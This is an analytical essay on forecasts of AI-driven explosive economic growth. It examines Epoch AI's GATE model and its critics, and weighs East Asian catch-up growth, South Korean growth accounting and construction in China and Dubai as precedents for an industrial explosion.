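Growth of 23% a year doubles output in 3.3 years, much slower than the one-year doubling that Forethought expects for robots. But it would come early. Potlogea and Ho were surprised to find growth above 20% when AI could do just 30% of tasks. Growth passed 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, when 50% to 70% of tasks were automated.

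Epoch added three frictions to the GATE model to test whether it had left out something important. In the first, AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less research. In the second, investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks. In the third, people who lose their tasks to AI cannot move to other tasks. With all three frictions, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about the same as the fastest growth in twentieth-century East Asia. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

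None of these frictions makes construction slower or more expensive. Growth in the model stays fast even with weaker incentives and an inflexible workforce, but the exercise does not show whether it would stay fast under a hard limit on how quickly factories can expand. That question matters more for an industrial explosion.

The model's biggest visible error is in investment. It calculates that the best amount for the world to spend on AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project, one of the largest commitments at the time. Assuming that developers capture only part of the benefit barely changed the figure, and adding investor uncertainty reduced it to 15% of world output.

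The planner spends this much despite the steep cost of computing because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would capture much of that value. If all $25 trillion went on equipment, the planner would spend 125 times the model's starting figure of $200 billion but get only about four times as much new computing power.

Potlogea and Ho say they don't know why real investors spend so much less. They suggest fear of regulation or taxes, doubts about the cost of automating physical work, and the possibility that the model is wrong in ways investors can see. The model's 23% growth in 2027 depended on a surge of investment in 2025 that didn't happen.

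### Criticism from both sides

Epoch AI asked two outside reviewers for comments and published them on its website. One reviewer, the economist Ben Golub, called the model an impressive achievement and recommended publication. His main objection was that the model fixes how much people and AI depend on each other. AI that starts by helping experienced staff might later replace or supervise them, and he thought that allowing for this could change the results substantially. The published paper describes this fixed relationship as a limitation and cites the study of changing roles that Golub recommended.

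Golub also disliked saying that an economy "accumulates" digital workers, since it really accumulates algorithms and specialised machines. A footnote in the paper justifies the phrase as a metaphor that keeps the mathematics simple. His third request, which matters more here, was for the team to explain its choice of formulas, especially the one for the adjustment cost of capital. The published paper says only that its treatment is "in line with the existing literature". That is a fair answer for an economy growing at 3% a year, but the model applies the formula at speeds the literature does not cover.

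Two other economists, Benzell and Fradkin (2025), gave more weight to physical constraints. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, they put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell reasoned that even if AI could do all remote work at once, that would cover only about a quarter of jobs, and there would be no time to build equipment for the rest. He also objected that the model treats all physical capital as alike, when full automation might require replacing most of today's equipment with a different kind. Fradkin compared this to replacing petrol cars with electric ones, which is still far from finished.

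This is a serious objection to applying the model to factories. In its equations, a dollar of warehouse shelving built for human workers is as useful to a fully automated economy as a dollar of robots. If half of today's capital became useless, the useful stock would have to double to return to its original size. But Benzell and Fradkin also thought the model was too pessimistic in one respect, because its AI never invents anything that makes other machines more productive.

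Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, thought the model's projections were much too slow. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he wrote that it makes "fatal assumptions" that amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. The model's 95th-percentile scenario was less aggressive than the future he considered most likely. He asked in particular whether AI could change how fast companies build chip plants, or even bypass the existing chip industry.

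Potlogea and Ho later answered both camps. They agreed that the model leaves out robots, the slow spread of technology and the market power of AI companies, all of which would slow growth. They also agreed that it leaves out general gains in productivity and cannot produce a rapid improvement in software without absurdly fast growth in the whole economy. They concluded that anyone who is nearly certain that explosive growth will or won't happen is overconfident. That is a reasonable warning against certainty, but criticism from both sides doesn't show that the model's numbers are about right, because the errors in one direction may be larger than those in the other.

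AI never reduces the timescale in the model, but Greenblatt's question about chip plants can be explored by lowering it in the equation. Kokotajlo guessed a fivefold speed-up for factory conversion. If superintelligence sped up the building of chip plants by as much, and the timescale fell in proportion from 2 years to 0.4, doubling the stock of computing in a year would cost about 1.8 times the normal price instead of 10 times. The shortest timescale the model permits is 1 year, which gives a multiple of 3.75. A fivefold speed-up would also require companies to finish chip plants in about five months, while Denain and Rivière's best case for an ordinary factory in China, with no limit on the budget, is six to nine months.

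## East Asian catch-up growth as a yardstick

Potlogea and Ho compared the 12% growth from GATE with three frictions to East Asia's peak growth rates in the twentieth century, but they did not say which country, year or dataset they meant. They used East Asia only as a comparison, so it did not affect GATE's 12% result. Other forecasters rely more heavily on East Asia's growth.

### How fast the economies grew

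The averages below for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan come from a table by the economists Kim and Lau, reproduced in *Economic Growth in East Asia*. The Chinese average appears in Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, published four years before Forethought's note. The single-year peaks are rounded figures from national accounts, and China's is its highest since market reforms began in 1978.

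| Economy | Period | Average GDP growth | Doubling time of GDP | Fastest single year |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Japan | 1957–90 | 6.7% | 10.7 years | about 13% |
| South Korea | 1960–90 | 8.6% | 8.4 years | about 15% |
| Taiwan | 1953–90 | 8.7% | 8.3 years | about 14% |
| China | 1979–2018 | 9.5% | 7.6 years | about 15% |

Japan's average is low because it includes the slower years after 1973. Between the mid-1950s and 1973, its economy grew by about 9% a year. As an example of what such rates do over a generation, *Growth in East Asia* (Sarel, 1995) reports that the average South Korean in 1990 was at least 638% richer than their parents had been in 1960, compared with 72% for the average person outside Asia.

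GATE's 12% is therefore higher than any of the long-run averages and slightly lower than the best single years. It is also a rate for the whole world, which cannot catch up by copying richer economies.

Manufacturing output is a better measure of an industrial explosion than GDP, which also covers farming, shops and services. In *The Tyranny of Numbers*, Young (1994) found that South Korean manufacturing output grew by about 15% a year from 1966 to 1990, and by about 23% a year from 1966 to 1970. The higher figure equals the growth in the world economy for 2027 under GATE's default settings.

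| Yearly growth of output | Doubling time | Example |
|---:|---:|---|
| 10% | 7.3 years | China's long-run growth, rounded up |
| 12% | 6.1 years | GATE with three frictions |
| 15% | 5.0 years | The best single years in South Korea and China |
| 23% | 3.4 years | South Korean manufacturing, 1966–70 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | The usual threshold for explosive growth |
| 100% | 1 year | The doubling time that several forecasters expect |

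Output grows 14-fold in a decade at 30% a year and about 1,000-fold at 100%. Growth of 30%, though faster than East Asia's, is therefore further from an industrial explosion than the annual percentages alone suggest.

### More machines and more workers

The economist Alwyn Young estimated how much of this growth came from using capital and labour more productively, and how much came from having more of them. He studied Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan with the same kind of equation that Field used for wartime America, weighting the growth of labour and capital by their shares of income (the fractions that went to workers and to owners of capital). He counted a more educated workforce as a larger labour input because educated workers earn more. His growth rates are continuously compounded, which makes them slightly lower than ordinary yearly rates but lets the parts add up to total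 growth.

| Economy | Output | Capital | Labour | Productivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.5% | 11.5% | 5.7% | −0.3% |
| South Korea outside farming, 1966–90 | 10.4% | 13.7% | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Taiwan outside farming, 1966–90 | 9.1% | 12.3% | 5.1% | 1.9% |

In South Korea, workers received 68% of income outside farming. Labour growth therefore contributed about 4.4 percentage points a year (0.68 × 6.4), and capital growth contributed about the same (0.32 × 13.7). Productivity accounts for only about 15% of output growth. The published version, Young (1995), also finds that the accumulation of inputs played the fundamental role.

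The extra labour came partly from a rise in the share of South Koreans who worked, from 27% in 1966 to 36% in 1990. Many people also left farms for factories, and the proportion of workers with at least some secondary education rose from 27% to 75% over the same period. The country's investment rose from about 5% of GDP in the early 1950s to nearly 40% in 1991. Young points out that productivity grew faster in Italy and West Germany after the war than in any of his four economies. Japan's productivity grew 4.1% a year from 1952 to 1973, so better methods contributed much more to its boom.

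Such results depend on what counts as capital. Christensen and Cummings had earlier estimated that South Korean productivity grew by 4.1% a year from 1960 to 1973. Young attributes much of the difference between their estimate and his to farmland, which they included in the capital stock. Because the quantity of land did not change, their measure of capital grew by only 3.4% a year, although business buildings and equipment grew by 12% to 16%.

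In 2002 the economist Chang-Tai Hsieh made the best-known challenge to Young, using prices instead of quantities. In Young's data, Singapore's capital grew three percentage points a year faster than its output, so capital per unit of output roughly doubled in 24 years. If owners of capital kept the same share of income, the return on each unit must have halved. Hsieh found that returns in Singapore had stayed about constant, which suggests that the national accounts overstate how much capital the country built. His method raised estimated productivity growth by more than two percentage points a year for Singapore and by about one point for Taiwan. His estimate for South Korea was about the same as Young's, so the South Korean figures are safer to use here.

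Another objection is that better technology attracts investment. In the standard growth model, crediting productivity with the capital it attracts means dividing its contribution by labour's share of income. This raises productivity's contribution in South Korea from 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points, or from 15% to 23% of the total, so inputs still account for most of the growth.

Technology that arrives inside a machine is harder to correct for. When a South Korean mill bought a modern foreign loom, it gained both equipment and a better way to weave, but growth accounting records mainly the equipment. So Young's figures don't show that South Korea could have grown as fast by installing more looms of the old design.

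### If South Korea could have built its workers

Young's result matters because an industrial explosion would also begin with more machines and more workers. An economy that manufactures robots can keep adding both, but it can't keep borrowing technology once it has the best available. Kim and Lau estimate that technical progress supplied 46% of Japan's growth but only 14% of South Korea's and 15% of Taiwan's. Without technical progress, Japan would have grown by about 3.6% a year and the other two by about 7.4%. South Korea and Taiwan are therefore closer precedents than Japan.

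The resemblance ends when the supply of new workers runs out. Young calls the gains "one-shot increases", because a country can move its farm workers into factories only once, and the share of people who work can't rise past 100%. A robot factory can keep adding robot workers until it runs short of materials, energy or sites.

South Korea's accounts give a rough estimate of how much that limit slowed growth. Suppose labour outside farming had grown as fast as capital, at 13.7% a year instead of 6.4%, with no extra spending. Output would have grown by 13.7% plus 1.6% from productivity, or 15.3% a year in Young's terms. It would have doubled in 4.5 years rather than 6.7, which is still far slower than a one-year doubling.

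Reinvestment makes a bigger difference. In the late 1960s the value of South Korea's capital outside farming grew by about 16.7% a year. If investment was a quarter of output, which fits Young's figures, and 6.5% of capital wore out each year, the country was adding new capital equal to 23.2% of the existing stock each year. Investing three-quarters of output would have tripled that to 69.6%. After wear, the stock would have grown by about 63% a year and doubled in 13 months. The same calculation for the late 1980s, with investment starting at 35% of output and capital growing by 10.5% a year, gives a doubling time of 28 months.

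These figures overlap with the 15 to 36 months Binder gets if people consume about half of what an automated economy could reinvest. They are still optimistic, because they leave out the cost of robots and assume that South Korea could have bought far more machinery at the same price. They also assume that people consume only a quarter of what they produce. No East Asian country came close to consuming so little, which would have been very hard while workers needed food and housing.

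### Savings rates and Chinese growth

Erdil and Besiroglu use East Asia in two ways, and the less conspicuous one affects a result. In their simplest model, investment buys ordinary capital and AI workers, technology stands still, and growth reaches 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They estimate the computing cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, which requires s to be about 0.2, a normal rate for a Western country. This assumes that equipment wears out slowly. If 30% of it wore out each year, the required rate would be 0.4, and Erdil and Besiroglu answer that East Asian countries have saved that much.

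The model takes its savings rate from East Asia, and its growth depends heavily on that rate. With 30% wear and a savings rate of 0.2, growth would be zero. Young's data support the higher East Asian rate, but only for some countries. Investment in Singapore rose from 38% of GDP in 1980 to 47% in 1984, but in Taiwan it stayed around 20% after the mid-1970s.

The savings rate also affects how much slow construction reduces growth in the model. In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu let investment lag behind saving. They think the typical lag would be a few years and conclude that they can safely ignore it. If capital wears out slowly, their equation gives 30% growth at a savings rate of 0.2 with no lag, but only 19% with a three-year lag. With the same lag, a savings rate of 0.4 gives 31%. The lag may be small compared with the model's other uncertainties, but at Western savings rates it reduces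 growth to well below the threshold for explosive growth.

They use the region more visibly to answer the worry that the world could not build physical capital quickly enough. China, they write, has sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in single years, so explosive growth needs only a doubling of the higher figure, with AI helping to do the work. This comparison does not enter their equations, but it contributes to their judgement that fixed inputs or slow capital growth are unlikely to prevent explosive growth. On their scale, "unlikely" means a probability of 10% to 33%.

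Young's figures are a more direct measure than GDP of how quickly a country can build capital. South Korea's capital outside farming, weighted by what each type earned, grew by about 22% a year from 1966 to 1970. In mining, utilities and construction, the unweighted stock grew by 30% a year. These rates make a 30% expansion look more feasible than China's GDP growth does. But this growth lasted only four years, began from a small base, and relied on machinery that South Korea could buy abroad.

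### Davidson's answer to the Chinese record

Davidson considers the opposite argument, that 30% growth is impossible because even China never sustained more than 10%. He replies that the same reasoning would have failed before. World output grew by about 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% around 1900, and each rate was higher than any seen before. Someone in 1750 who treated the historical maximum as a limit would have ruled out modern growth rates.

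This shows that a record can be broken, but not how soon the next one will come. By Davidson's dates, the last tenfold increase took about 500 years. He argues that the intervals have been getting shorter, since the previous tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years.

Elsewhere in the report, he uses China to support his case for fast growth. He writes that large economies have already grown by 10% a year, so explosive growth would be "only 3X as fast", although he concedes that these economies were catching up. In his appendix, he states the objection using a peak of 8% for China and says no country has ever grown faster than 10%. Both figures are too low, and he gives China's average growth over four decades as 9.5% in his own footnote.

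Davidson, too, uses China as a comparison. He puts the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than 50%, but says he has spent very little time on that question. He bases his main case on growth theory and thousands of years of world output. AI 2027 also lists China's growth among its reference points, but does not use that growth to calculate its one-year doubling.

### Building in China and Dubai

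Carl Shulman instead uses the region to argue that governments permit far more construction when the rewards are large. Interviewing him for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin doubted that a world that struggles to build a dozen nuclear power plants a year would ever build thousands every few months. Rich countries tightly restrict where anyone may build a house, a factory or a power station. In response, Shulman pointed to the cities that China and Dubai had built "at incredible rates".

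He expects some country to become a haven for the robot economy. If the United States refused to allow the construction and the United Arab Emirates could multiply its income a hundredfold by allowing it, he thinks the Emirates would go ahead, and that their success would put pressure on other countries. Nuclear power offered no comparable gain. France could build reactors for itself but couldn't power the world with them, and no country lost a war because it lacked civilian reactors.

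Shulman uses China and Dubai to show that governments sometimes allow very fast building, and one or two cases are enough to establish that. He gives no growth rate for either place, and his doubling time of months comes from other calculations. Dubai relied heavily on migrant workers, so it resembles an economy that can add labour when it needs it, but those workers and much of its material came from abroad. Dubai is therefore good evidence that a haven could start quickly, but much weaker evidence that it could keep doubling after it outgrew its suppliers.

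Shulman also mentions Japan, which has few natural resources per person but a large population, much capital and very large output. He uses it to argue that doubling the number of workers roughly doubles production once capital has caught up. This supports the idea that robots could expand an economy in proportion to their numbers, but again doesn't show how fast that would happen.

### A ceiling or an underestimate?

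One could read the East Asian record as a ceiling on how fast an economy can grow. These countries had strong governments, high savings and proven technology to copy, but their GDP took more than seven years to double. They also had millions of farm workers ready to move into other jobs. In South Korea, labour input outside farming grew by more than 10% a year from 1966 to 1970, yet non-farm output took almost five years to double, so a shortage of workers can't have been the only limit on its growth.

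East Asia's growth record would be a ceiling only if the other constraints on these countries remained after automation. Some might, such as the time needed to plan a port or commission a steelworks. But a fully automated economy would not have to spend most of its income on households, because robots don't need wages. South Korea's growth in the late 1960s was limited partly by how little it could save, and an automated economy could avoid that limit if its owners chose to save more.

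Others would say that the record understates what AI could do, because people reproduce and learn slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu make a version of this argument with a standard model where growth depends on the number of researchers and output grows about 1.5 times as fast as population. They calculate that growth could reach high single digits or low double digits if women each raised about ten children, roughly the most they could. They note that the fastest growth on record is in this range.

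The formula fits the fastest-growing countries less well. South Korea's population grew by only 1.8% a year from 1966 to 1990, for which the formula gives GDP growth of 2.7% a year, but actual growth was 8.5%. The country grew faster by investing more, educating its workers, moving them off farms and borrowing technology, so its growth is poor evidence that birth rates set the maximum.

Labour was still a limit, since capital in all four of Young's economies grew much faster than the workforce. But treating East Asia's record as an underestimate of how fast a robot economy could grow assumes that robots could do nearly all the work at low cost, that their owners would reinvest most of what they produced, and that everything else could expand at the same pace. The last assumption is the hardest to support with East Asian evidence. South Korea could order machine tools from Japan and sell its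 ships and textiles to Americans, whereas a world economy doubling every year would have to make all its own machine tools and find uses for everything it produced.
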